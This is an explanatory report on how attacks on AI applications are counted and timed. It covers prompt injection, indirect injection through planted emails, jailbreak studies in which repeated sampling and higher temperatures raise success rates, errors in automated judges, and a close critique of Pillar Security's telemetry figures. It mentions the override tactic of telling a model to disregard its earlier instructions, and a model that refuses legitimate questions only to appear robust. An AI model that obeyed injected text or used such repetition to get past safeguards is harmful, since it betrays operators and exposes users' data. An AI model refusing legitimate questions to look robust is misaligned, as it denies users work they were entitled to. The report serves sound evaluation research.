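# How quickly attacks on AI systems succeed, and how far vendor statistics can be trusted

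## What is being measured when an attack on an AI system is counted or timed

An AI application is a product built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write more of it. The product's operator gives the model standing instructions, connects it to documents and databases, filters its inputs and outputs, and often adds tools that let it send an email or change a booking. Usually one company trains the model and another builds the product. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, describes a market in which a few general models support a great many applications. A weakness in one model can therefore appear in many products, and each product can add weaknesses of its own.

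Companies that sell protection for AI systems also publish statistics about attacks on them. Pillar Security's *The State of Attacks on GenAI* puts the average time to complete an attack at 42 seconds, and Zscaler puts the median time to a first critical failure at 16 minutes. Readers can't tell what such figures mean unless they know what the company counted, when it started timing, and how it treated failed attacks.

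### How attackers get in

The simplest way to attack an AI system is through the prompt, the text that a user types. For example, a customer of an online shop might write a message that gets the shop's chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions, including its discount rules. This is a prompt injection, which is text that makes an AI application follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety rules forbid, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that works for nearly all forbidden requests in a domain. These categories overlap because the same message can both override the operator's instructions and break the model's safety rules.

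Attackers can also plant text in material that the application reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. For example, if an assistant summarises a user's inbox, a stranger could send an email with a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the other messages. The victim is often the application's user, who typed nothing unusual. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data through a single channel. NIST compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old weakness of websites in which a database runs a visitor's data as a command.

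Attacks can also target the software around the model, which has the same kinds of flaws as other software. For example, a company might put its chatbot's server online without setting a password on the administration page, and a stranger could then download every conversation without interacting with the model.

These routes take very different amounts of effort. An automated scan for open servers and a specialist's days of work to get around a model's safety rules both count as "an attack on an AI system", so an average over the two would not describe either accurately.

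### A rate needs a numerator, a denominator and a judge

The usual statistic is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues define it in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) as the fraction of attacks that a judge deems successful. They point out that the name is misleading, because published rates usually count the attacker's goals, not the separate attacks. In an invented example, a tester lists five things a shop's chatbot must never do and tries 20 times to make it do each one. Five of the 100 attempts work, one for each goal. The tester can truthfully report that 5% of attempts succeeded, that 100% of goals were achieved, or that the one application tested was vulnerable.

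The unit of analysis is what the tester counts as one case (an attempt, a goal, a conversation, an application or an organisation). The attempt budget is the number of tries or the amount of time an attacker gets before the tester records the result. A success rate reported without either is close to meaningless, since a bigger budget can raise the share of goals reached even when the chatbot is unchanged.

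The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. A crude rule might count every reply that lacks a refusal as a success, including nonsense and harmless answers. A rule can also be exact but useless, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example of a test that counts any reply containing the word "hibiscus" as a safety failure. Errors can also favor the model. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems, a model that refuses every sensitive question, including legitimate ones, will look robust on a test that measures only refusals.

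Even when attempts are judged accurately, a success rate describes only the attempts in the sample. Generalizing from it to "AI applications fall to one attack in five" is justified only if the tested applications and attacks resemble the wider population, which needs a separate argument. A larger sample does not solve this problem if the way it was selected makes it unrepresentative.

### A time needs a start, an end and a rule for failures

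Medical statisticians have long studied timing because they need to know how long patients live after a treatment. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, a tutorial for clinical researchers, describes survival data as the time from a well-defined date, such as enrolment in a study, to a given endpoint, such as death or relapse.

An attack has no natural starting point, so timing could begin with the attacker's first message or on the first day of preparation. If someone pastes in a method that another person spent three weeks perfecting, the attack may take half a minute by the first measure and three weeks by the second. Timing could likewise stop at the first forbidden sentence, at the first leaked record, or when a judge confirms the success.

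Attack times also depend on whether they count elapsed time or hours of work. The Stanford chapter contrasts 50 testers who spend an hour each on a wide range of attacks with five experts who spend ten hours each on a single kind. Both efforts total 50 hours, but the first covers more kinds of attack and the second finds harder ones. The total hours are themselves an estimate. To estimate how long testers had spent attacking a safeguard built by the AI developer Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) divided the period into equal blocks and counted a tester as active in any block with at least one query. It chose the block length that brought the total closest to the hours testers had reported in a survey, though it concedes that those self-reports may overstate the time.

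The hardest part is deciding how to handle attacks that never succeed. In another invented example, ten people attack the same application. One succeeds after 40 seconds and another after 44. The other eight give up after trying for an hour.

The mean time among the successes is (40 + 44) / 2 = 42 seconds. A security team might want this figure, since it suggests how little time there is to react to an attack that is going to work. But it leaves out eight of the ten attackers. If 90 more people had tried and failed, it would still be 42 seconds.

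The median time to success for all ten attackers is the time by which half of them have succeeded. *Survival analysis (Kaplan-Meier curves)* (Lira, Antunes-Foschini and Rocha, 2020) defines median survival the same way. Only two of the ten have succeeded after an hour, so the median is more than an hour. We can't say how much more, and if the remaining eight would never have succeeded, there is no finite median.

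Statisticians call the eight unfinished cases censored, meaning that the event had not happened when observation stopped. *Censoring in Clinical Trials* (Prinja, Gupta and Verma, 2010) explains that censoring makes ordinary averages unusable for survival times. Dropping the eight cases gives a mean of 42 seconds. Counting each as a success at one hour, when the attempt ended, gives a mean of about 48 minutes, which is only a lower limit on the true mean.

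The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier method, uses each unfinished case for as long as it lasted. At every success it multiplies the share still holding out by one minus the number of successes divided by the number of attackers still trying:

- after 40 seconds: 1 − 1/10 = 0.9
- after 44 seconds: 0.9 × (1 − 1/9) = 0.8

From then on the curve stays flat at 0.8 until the hour is up. It never falls to 0.5, so the study has no median. Two attackers, 20% of the total, succeeded within the hour, both in under a minute.

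A simulated medical trial in *The new normal?*, a paper on the selective removal of data, shows how much an omission can distort a result. The 300 simulated patients had a median survival of 17.1 months. When the researchers left out the 47 who died within six months, the median rose to 22.9 months and a useless treatment appeared to work. Attack statistics that include only successes leave out the longest times rather than the shortest, so the reported time is too short.

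Kaplan–Meier assumes that attackers who drop out would have been as likely to succeed as those who continued. This does no harm in the example, where everyone stops at the same hour. But in live traffic attackers leave when they choose, and those who leave early may well be the ones who were making little progress. If so, the method makes the application look quicker to break than it is.

Some AI researchers have adopted this way of counting. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are applications that carry out tasks through tools. They allowed up to ten attack strategies per request, with up to ten turns in each, and recorded the number of the first strategy that worked, or infinity if none did. They plot the share of requests broken within one strategy, within two and so on, and call the result a discovery curve. Adding up the curve's heights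 gives a single score, which is higher when attacks succeed earlier. Suppose two agents each fail on 20% of requests within ten strategies. If all the failures come at the first strategy, the score is 10 × 0.2 = 2. If they all come at the tenth, it is 0.2. The plain success rate would be 20% for both agents. Because the score is based on strategies rather than time, it cannot be compared with a figure in seconds.

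### Where the figures come from

There are eight main kinds of evidence about attacks, and most bear on either how quickly attacks succeed or how common they are, but not both. In the table, "red teaming" means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| Kind of evidence | Speed | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry: records that a security product collects from its customers' live systems | Can time real attacks, if the records mark where each one begins and ends | Covers one company's customers, and only the attacks that the product recognised |
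| Commissioned tests: red teaming that an organisation orders for its own systems | Can time authorised testers, whose skill and tools may differ from an attacker's | Can find how many of the tested systems have a flaw, but not how often outsiders attack them |
| Laboratory evaluations: controlled tests by researchers, developers or public bodies | Can fix the start, the end and the attempt budget in advance | Can compare models under set conditions, but not count attacks in the world |
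| Competitions: many people attack prepared targets, often for prizes | Can give the number of tries or hours that a motivated crowd needs | Cannot show how many people would attack without the prize |
| Honeypots: decoy systems that record who attacks them and how | Can time the gap between going online and the first probe | Can count visits to a decoy, but not successes against defended systems |
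| Web crawls: automated searches of web pages for hidden instructions | Cannot time anything an application did with the text | Can count planted text in the pages searched, but not the applications that obeyed it |
| Surveys: organisations answer questions about their experience | Can collect recollections, which are poor evidence for seconds or minutes | Can estimate how many organisations noticed and admit an attack, if the sample is sound |
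| Incident records: collections of known cases | Can sometimes reconstruct the course of one case | Can give a rough minimum, but no rate, because nobody knows the total number of attempts |

People often do red teaming without intending to measure anything. Chouldechova and colleagues describe much of it as a kind of "existence proof". A tester who breaks an application has shown that it can be broken, which may be all the owner wanted to know, but not how often it would be. Nor does failing to find a weakness prove that none exists. NIST cautions that evaluations may miss what attackers with more time, resources or luck could find, and that a result holds only for the moment of the test.

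Practitioners' rankings and incident counts can also disagree about the same risk. In August 2026 OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models. Practitioners had ranked prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the list on raw incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting prompt injection hard, so that fewer clean cases reach a public database. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer quoted on ReversingLabs' blog, reads the low count as a sign that defences are working. He adds that a vote records what practitioners worry about, while incident data record what has caused harm.

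The distinction is sound, but the data do not establish the explanation. Recorded incidents could also be few because attackers seldom tried, or because victims did not notice the attacks or did not report them. An incident count cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The vote cannot either, because practitioners may be worried by demonstrations they have seen rather than by attacks on their own systems.

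### Who stands behind a number

People in this field use "independent" loosely, so it helps to ask separately who chose the targets, who judged success, who can check the data, and who gains from a high or low number.

The last question, who gains from the figure, is the easiest to answer but also the one most easily overused. A company that sells protection gains when attacks look fast and common. New India Abroad's *AI adoption widens security gaps* reported Zscaler's test results together with a company executive's advice to deploy "Zero Trust architecture", the kind of product that Zscaler sells. AI developers gain from low success rates and long times, so any overstatement in the testers' hours that Anthropic used would have made its safeguard look stronger. Academic researchers who propose a new attack also have an interest, because they want it to beat the old ones.

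Sources that look neutral can also have commercial interests. Many honeypot operators sell security products, and a decoy that attracts thousands of probes makes good advertising. OWASP is a non-profit, but its AI project takes industry sponsors, including Trend Micro, the security company that published *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*. These interests do not make a figure false. A vendor may see real attacks that nobody else can see, and a developer may know its own safeguards better than any outsider. But readers can use a source's interests to judge in which direction its figures might be wrong.

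Such an error could come from the choice of targets or of the judge. Clients who order a security test may already suspect a problem, and a developer can choose which model to hand over and which safeguards to switch on. A security product that flags an attack and also records whether it succeeded is judging its own performance.

Access to the data matters most because it lets an outsider correct for the other factors. Anyone with the full log of attempts, including failures, can change the unit of analysis, try another judge or compute the median for all attackers. Otherwise, readers have to trust the publisher's figures. Academic studies can also be hard to check. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release.

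## A re-analysis of published jailbreak studies: how counting rules and judges change the success rate

Two teams can attack the same model with the same list of forbidden requests, make no arithmetic mistakes, and still publish very different success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined several well-known jailbreak studies to see how this happens, and published a position paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. All six researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI products and so benefits when readers discount high success rates. But most of their argument is arithmetic that anyone can check, and they reran parts of two studies themselves.

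### What a success rate estimates

The argument begins with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the usual one. Doctors use each percentage to estimate survival in the wider population of future patients. If the 65% had instead been measured after two years and the 40% after three, the comparison would be invalid, and enrolling more patients would not fix it.

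An attack success rate is also an estimate of something nobody observes directly, the probability that an attack succeeds under a given threat model. A threat model, as Chouldechova and colleagues define it, specifies what counts as success, which goals the attackers have, and the conditions they work under, such as what they know about the target and how many tries they get. Changing any of these changes the probability. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows how much the conditions can matter. It reports tests of indirect prompt injection against an agent built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and the strongest attack that the testers developed for this model worked 81% of the time.

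Comparing two rates makes sense if they estimate comparable quantities and each measures its own quantity accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity. A difference between two rates can be statistically significant even if one or both conditions fail.

### One response against the best of 392

The main case in the re-analysis is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who proposed a jailbreak method called Generation Exploitation. They tested it and an older method, GCG, on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

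GCG adds a string of characters to a forbidden request and adjusts the string over 500 steps. Huang and colleagues used the string from the last step to collect one response per request, which they passed to their judge, a small classifier. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They tried 49 settings and collected eight responses at each, or 392 per request. Another classifier picked the response most likely to count as a success, and the judge evaluated only that one. GCG therefore had one chance to succeed on each request, while Generation Exploitation had 392.

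Suppose each response succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* responses then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 392, this comes to 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98, so a goal that an attacker would reach on only 1% of single tries almost always counts as reached. Even with *p* = 0.001, the result is 0.32, which happens to be about the rate reported for GCG.

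The calculation simplifies the original procedure, in which the judge ruled on one selected response rather than on all 392. When Chouldechova and colleagues tested both versions, the selection step lowered the success rate only modestly. They show that the figures 0.89 and 0.31 cannot establish which method is better, but they do not show that GCG is. They suggest that a fairer test would count GCG as successful if it succeeded at any of 392 of its 500 steps.

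The independence assumption is reasonable when a tester sends the same request in a new conversation each time, since the model keeps no memory of earlier tries. It fails when the attacker learns from each reply, or when the operator blocks an account after several suspicious messages.

The formula also needs a single value of *p*, but goals differ in difficulty. Imagine ten goals with an average success rate of 20% per try. If each goal has a 20% chance, 50 tries at each will almost certainly reach all ten. If two goals always work and the other eight never do, the average is still 20%, but 50 tries at each reach only two. In NIST's test of five hijacking tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts at each task, whereas the formula with *p* = 0.57 would have predicted practically 100%. Using an average over unequal goals always overstates the effect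 of repeated attempts, so the calculation has to be done goal by goal.

### Plain requests, asked again and again

Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some word-choice settings make a model more vulnerable. To test this, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of the same 100 harmful requests at every setting. At nearly every setting, about 20% of the 13B model's individual responses succeeded. But at higher temperatures, which make the model's choice of words more random, more of the requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

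A higher temperature raises the success rate over many tries, even when a single try is no more likely to work, because it spreads the successes over more goals. In an invented example with two goals, a low temperature gives success rates of 60% and 0% per try, and a high temperature gives 57% and 3%. The average is 30% in both cases. With 49 tries, the chance of reaching the harder goal rises from zero to 1 − 0.97^49, or about 78%, while the easier one remains almost certain. The average share of goals reached therefore rises from 50% to 89%. On the smaller 7B version of Llama 2, however, single-response success did climb more clearly with temperature.

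If repeated tries account for so much of the success rate, an elaborate jailbreak should have to beat plain repetition before its design gets credit. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing each method about 50 tries per goal but giving their baseline, the undisguised forbidden request, only one. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 tries as well, at a high temperature, on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the comparison. It succeeded on 83% of the 160 goals. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88%, give or take 4 points, and many of the others had scored below 60%.

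The 83% was measured on a model from 2023 and is no guide to current ones. The 83% and the 88% also come from different judges, so they are not strictly comparable, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. The method will stay useful for longer than the score. Anyone who reports the best of *k* tries for a new attack should also report the best of *k* tries for the plain request.

Studies define "Top-1" differently. Some use it for the share of goals that at least one attack template achieves, and others use it for the success rate of the best single template. If a study tests two templates on ten goals, and one works on five goals while the other works on the remaining five, the score is 100% under the first definition and 50% under the second.

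### When the judge makes mistakes

So far the judge has been right every time. Real judges miss some successes and wrongly count some failures. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes. If α is the true success rate for single responses, the rate that a study will report on average is:

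E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

The first term is the real successes that the judge catches, and the second is the false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how one judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Real successes recognised (TPR) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Real failures counted as successes (FPR) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
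| Overall accuracy of the judge | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected reported rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For system A the sum is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46, and for system B it is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. System B looks 14 percentage points more vulnerable, and readers told only that the judge is "80% accurate" on both systems could not tell that the difference comes from the judge's errors. The same arithmetic applies when two different judges score one system.

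The problem gets worse as systems get safer. With system A's error rates and a true success rate of 1%, the expected reported rate is 0.76 × 0.01 + 0.16 × 0.99, or about 17%, nearly all of it false alarms. Researchers who know their judge's error rates can recover the true rate as (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which gives 0.5 for both systems in the table. But this correction requires error rates for the particular system being tested, which jailbreak studies rarely report.

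Judges' error rates probably do differ between systems. One team cited by Chouldechova and colleagues found that its judges often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for compliance, a mistake they seldom made with other models. In the same team's results, the success rate with a rule-based judge was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge built on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%, so which model appears safer depends on the judge.

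A judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of refusals as successes, independently each time, the earlier formula gives a 98% chance of at least one such error in 392 refusals, and a best-of-392 study would then count the goal as reached. Real errors are probably less independent, since a judge tends to misjudge the same kinds of text, but each extra try still adds another chance of a false success.

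### Changing only the judge

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the success rate depends on the judge by changing the judge and keeping everything else the same. The researchers, who work at Fujitsu, ran Garak, a widely used open-source scanner that sends prepared attacks to a model and reports a success rate for each category. They tested three models (Mistral-Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini) on 25 categories of attack, ran each scan three times, and kept about 23,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Two judges then labelled the same pairs. One was Garak's own set of evaluators, 82% of which are fixed rules such as searches for refusal phrases. The other was a language model, Grok-4.1, with general instructions for recognising a successful attack.

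The judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% in the "Continuation" category to 97% in "Misleading".

Two judges can disagree about individual responses and still produce the same success rate. If each counts ten successes that the other rejects, their totals are equal. "22 of 25 unstable" therefore means that the labels depend on the judge in most categories, and 5% is a low threshold for calling a category unstable. The published rate would not necessarily change much in all 22.

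To find out which judge was more often right, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the responses in the 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Garak's evaluators matched its labels on 72% of responses, and Grok-4.1 matched them on 89%. The gap was much wider in some categories, such as requests to write malware, where the figures were 21% and 95%. But Garak's evaluators did better in four categories, so replacing every rule with a language model would make some results worse.

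These percentages measure agreement with another language model, which may make the same mistakes as Grok. The team compared GPT-5.2's labels with human labels on 200 responses and found 93% agreement, but the human labels all came from the paper's first author. Some of the apparent errors may also be differences of definition, because a rule written for one narrow kind of attack may not count the same responses as a general instruction to look for "success". Erez and colleagues acknowledge this, suggesting that a category in which both judges score poorly may have an ambiguous success criterion.

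They also estimate that a reported rate could be off by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This margin is the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, so it assumes the worst case, in which every disagreement shifts the rate in the same direction. The typical error would be smaller. Better judging costs little. Using Grok for only the few categories with the most to gain raised overall agreement from 72% to about 82% and added 15 cents to a scan that cost roughly 15 dollars. Commercial test results, such as Zscaler's 16 minutes to a first critical failure, also depend on how failures were judged.

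*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more critical of language-model judges, finding that four published safety judges did little better than chance at matching human labels. Researchers in Munich and Montreal attacked four open models with 100 harmful requests and collected human labels for 6,642 responses. They tested the judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Accuracy also varied with the target model, as Chouldechova and colleagues had warned. On undisguised requests, one judge was right about 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

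The "coin flip" in the title describes how the four judges did on hard cases. People labelled only the responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget. Near-chance accuracy on those responses is compatible with the much higher agreement that Erez and colleagues found across all the responses in a category, including the easy ones. The paper also gives the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total, but they are 22%. If the counts are right, about four in five of the responses that the screening judge flagged were harmless.

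The same researchers then corrected the success rates of several attacks by multiplying each one by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. On one small model, this moved an attack called Best-of-N from first place to last. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless response by mistake. The correction can only lower a rate because it ignores successes that the judge missed, but the change in ranking is hard to dismiss. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. Voting among judges helped little because they were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong.

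### Forbidden requests that nobody forbade

Even with a perfect judge and a fair count, the success rate is misleading if the test requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten for each of 16 categories. Without any jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of them succeeded on the first try, depending on the model, and in some categories the figure was above 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that harmless ones were a simpler explanation for these rates than very unsafe models. The "adult content" category, for example, included a request for tips on using dating apps.

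The re-analysis compared each request in the "political activities" category with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force during the study. The policy banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific groups. Complying would have been a clear violation for only one of the ten requests. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many of the requests were questions about whether the model *could* do something, such as draft policy proposals for a candidate, without naming the candidate or the policies. Llama 3 responded to the policy proposal request by asking for more details. The one request that clearly fell under the ban was about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it.

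Chu and colleagues had singled out this category for having the highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 80%, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Seven cases are borderline, so another reader of the policy might find more violations than Chouldechova and colleagues did. But a success rate of 80% on a list with one clear violation is little evidence of how well the models followed the policy. Comparisons between categories are also weak because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. A higher rate for "adult content" than for "hate" may only mean that the "adult content" requests were easier.

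### What a study should report

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for researchers who want to compare success rates, not just show that a flaw exists. Researchers should define what they are measuring, for instance with an explicit threat model. They should check that the quantities they compare are comparable and would support their intended conclusion. They should make sure that complying with a test request would be a violation. And they should report the judge's error rates separately for each target system and attack method, correcting for them where they differ. Researchers have to plan for this in advance, because they can seldom repair a finished study unless they logged its attempts in great detail. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the existing logs were not enough.

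Official guidance published since then covers only part of this. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and to use the same graders for every model. Using the same graders is sensible but not sufficient, because a grader can err differently on different models, as the example of systems A and B shows. The document also does not cover red teaming. The draft that NIST released for comment in January 2026, described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, concerns automated benchmarks, with guidelines for other kinds of evaluation to follow.

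Kaur (2026), of APIsec Research Labs, replies most directly to these criticisms in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur accepts them but denies that they make safety tests worthless. The repeated-attempts formula shows which claims a test can support. If a model fails on a share *p* of requests, a test with *n* independent requests will find no failures with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a test of 520 requests, the size of the popular AdvBench benchmark, that probability is 0.5% if the model fails on one request in 100, but 59% if it fails on one in 1,000. A test that finds no failures is therefore strong evidence against common failures but not against rare ones. Getting the 59% below 5% would take about 3,000 requests.

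Those requests have to be independent, and often they are not. Many benchmarks contain groups of near-identical prompts, which tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur likewise counts 100 messages from a human expert as one trial if each message builds on the last reply.

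Kaur also objects to judging an attack method by its success rate alone. If a method breaks 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, its failure against a new model is no evidence of whether that model is safe. If it instead broke only 10% of safe models, the same failure would be nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. To measure this, testers need a reference model they already know to be unsafe. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their methods succeed against them.

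Kaur's proposed reporting template covers the unit of analysis, the exact number of trials and successes, the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between similar prompts. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows why these details matter. Anthropic reported harmful output for four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, but it had collected five responses to each prompt. It did not give the number of harmful responses out of the 1,640 collected, so readers cannot work out the risk for a single response. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one measurement with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. None of the documents gave the information needed to adjust for similar prompts.

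## Pillar Security's 42 seconds: a figure from customer telemetry

Pillar Security is a Tel Aviv company that sells software for protecting AI applications. In October 2024 it released *The State of Attacks on GenAI*, a report based on telemetry from more than 2,000 applications in live use. Pillar Security announced four main results:

- 20% of jailbreak attempts got past the application's guardrails, meaning its protections against forbidden inputs and outputs.
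- An attack took 42 seconds on average.
- A successful attack took five interactions with the application on average.
- 90% of successful attacks leaked sensitive data.

SC Media, a security news site, adds the range of times, from 4 seconds to 14 minutes.

The figures describe an earlier generation of AI. Security Boulevard's *Attacks on GenAI Models Can Take Seconds, Often Succeed* reports that attackers most often targeted OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3, which both companies have since replaced with newer models. But people still quote the results. IBM's *AI jailbreak*, an explainer that was still online in 2026, attributes them to "a recent study" and places them straight after a claim that jailbreak success rates are rising, which a single measurement cannot show.

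### The missing counts

The telemetry covers three months, according to Pillar Security's press release, *90% of Successful Attacks Seen in the Wild Resulted in Leaked Sensitive* (2024). The release, the announcement, the download page and the press accounts all omit the number of attacks. Readers therefore can't tell whether 20% means 20 successes in 100 attempts or 20,000 in 100,000.

The published times do set a minimum, if "average" means the ordinary mean. The longest attack lasted 14 minutes, or 840 seconds, and the shortest lasted 4 seconds. Even if every other attack had also taken only 4 seconds, it would take 22 attacks to bring the mean down to 42:

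(840 + 21 × 4) / 22 = 42

So Pillar must have timed at least about 22 attacks. The real number is presumably far larger, but the published figures do not show that.

The same sources do not explain how Pillar identified an attack or who judged whether it had succeeded. In the press release, Pillar Security says its "detection and evaluation engines" have the highest accuracy and precision, but it gives no error rates. The full report may define "attack" and "success", but these sources do not include the definitions.

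The 90% also depends on what Pillar counted as sensitive data, especially whether it included the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. Some system prompts contain business secrets, while others contain little more than the chatbot's name and an instruction to be polite. A library summary credited to Pillar Security describes "prompt leaking" as the main way successful attacks exposed sensitive information, and in some of the real cases SC Media describes, the application revealed its system prompt. Pillar therefore probably counted system prompts, although this is not explicit in its public summaries.

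If Pillar counts a chatbot's instructions as sensitive data, an attack that extracted only those instructions would be recorded both as a success and as a leak of sensitive data. A figure of 90% would then be unsurprising, and it would not mean that nine in ten successful attackers obtained customer records. The detection method could raise the figure further. Software can spot leaked text more easily than a subtly misleading answer, so a product that looks for leaks will mostly find successes that involve leaks.

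### From "an attack" to "a successful attack"

Pillar and the people who quoted it have applied the 42-second figure to different events. The wording had already changed in *20% of Generative AI ‘Jailbreak’ Attacks Succeed, With 90% Exposing Sensitive Data*, Jackson's report on the results for the news site TechRepublic.

| Source | What takes 42 seconds | What takes five interactions |
|---|---|---|
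| Pillar Security, announcement | to "complete an attack" | to "achieve a successful attack" |
| Pillar Security, questions and answers on the same page | to complete "successful jailbreak attacks" | the same |
| Pillar Security, press release | to "execute an attack" | to "complete a successful attack" |
| Security Boulevard | to "execute a jailbreak attack" | to "complete a successful attack" |
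| Jackson | to "break through" | the same |
| IBM | to "break through" | the same |

If the average attack time includes failed attempts, it may be low only because most people gave up quickly. Averaging only successful attacks would exclude those people.

The average time for all attacks can differ greatly from the average for successful ones. Suppose Pillar timed 100 attacks, 20 of which succeeded, and the average over all 100 was 42 seconds. The attacks then lasted 4,200 seconds in total. If the 80 failures took 20 seconds each, they took 1,600 seconds together, which leaves 2,600 seconds for the 20 successes, an average of 130 seconds. If the failures took 50 seconds each, the successes averaged only 10 seconds.

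The press release suggests that the 42-second figure covers all attacks, not only successful ones, because Pillar wrote "successful" in the sentence about five interactions but not in the one about 42 seconds. BetaNews' *Attacks on GenAI see sensitive data leaked* keeps that distinction, and Security Boulevard calls the four-second case an "attack attempt". This evidence is weak, though, and Pillar's own questions and answers contradict it.

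On either reading, 42 seconds probably leaves out much of an attacker's effort. Pillar Security reports that attackers often try dozens of times, which is hard to fit into 42 seconds and five interactions unless each try counts as a new attack. In that case, someone who failed 30 times and succeeded on the next try could be recorded as taking a few seconds. Telemetry from the target also can't include preparation done elsewhere, but the most common technique, according to SC Media, was to tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions, which takes no preparation.

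Pillar also wrote that attacks happen "at machine speed". If its averages of 42 seconds and five interactions describe the same attacks, they work out to 8.4 seconds per interaction, including the application's reply. That is quick for someone composing careful messages, but a person who pastes text or types a few words could maintain that pace.

### Which applications Pillar could see

Companies that pay for monitoring are not a random sample. They may protect their applications better than most, or they may have bought the product because they already had a problem. Pillar also doesn't say in its public summaries how many customers are behind the 2,000 applications, and one large customer could account for hundreds.

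SC Media reports that customer-support chatbots made up 57.6% of the applications and chatbots for personalised customer interactions another 17.3%, so about three quarters of the sample dealt with customers. By industry, more than 30% of the applications were in education, including tutoring tools. A university's support chatbot would count as both customer support and education. Results from such a sample are a poor guide to coding assistants or to agents that can send email and move money.

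Press accounts describe customer-service applications as the most targeted, with 25% of all attacks. But if these are the same support chatbots that made up 57.6% of applications, they attracted fewer attacks on average than other applications did. For every 1,000 attacks on 2,000 applications, 250 would have hit the 1,152 support chatbots, or about 0.2 each, and 750 would have hit the other 848 applications, or about 0.9 each. Similarly, a person typing into a shop's chatbot often doesn't know which model it uses, so GPT-4 may have been the most targeted commercial model because the most applications ran on it.

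Pillar also reported that prompt injections had become more frequent. Its chief executive said in *Safeguarding the Future* (Sarig, 2024) that the company protected over 1,000 applications in May 2024, and by October the report covered more than 2,000. If applications were still joining during the three months, the number of attacks would have grown even if attackers behaved the same way. A rate per application or per million messages would have avoided this problem.

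Some of the October report's findings were not new either, and its main addition was the numbers. In May, Sarig had already written that attacks work in any language the model understands, that attackers try dozens of times, and that commercial models resist attacks much better than open ones.

### Missed attacks, false alarms and curious users

A security product's data leaves out the attacks the product fails to recognise. Those attacks may be the ones most likely to get past the application's own filters, in which case the published success rate is too low. The average time could also be too short. Sarig warned that a single prompt may look harmless and that only monitoring the whole session reveals the attack. Attacks spread over many harmless-looking messages are therefore hard to detect, and they take longer than most, so missing them lowers the average.

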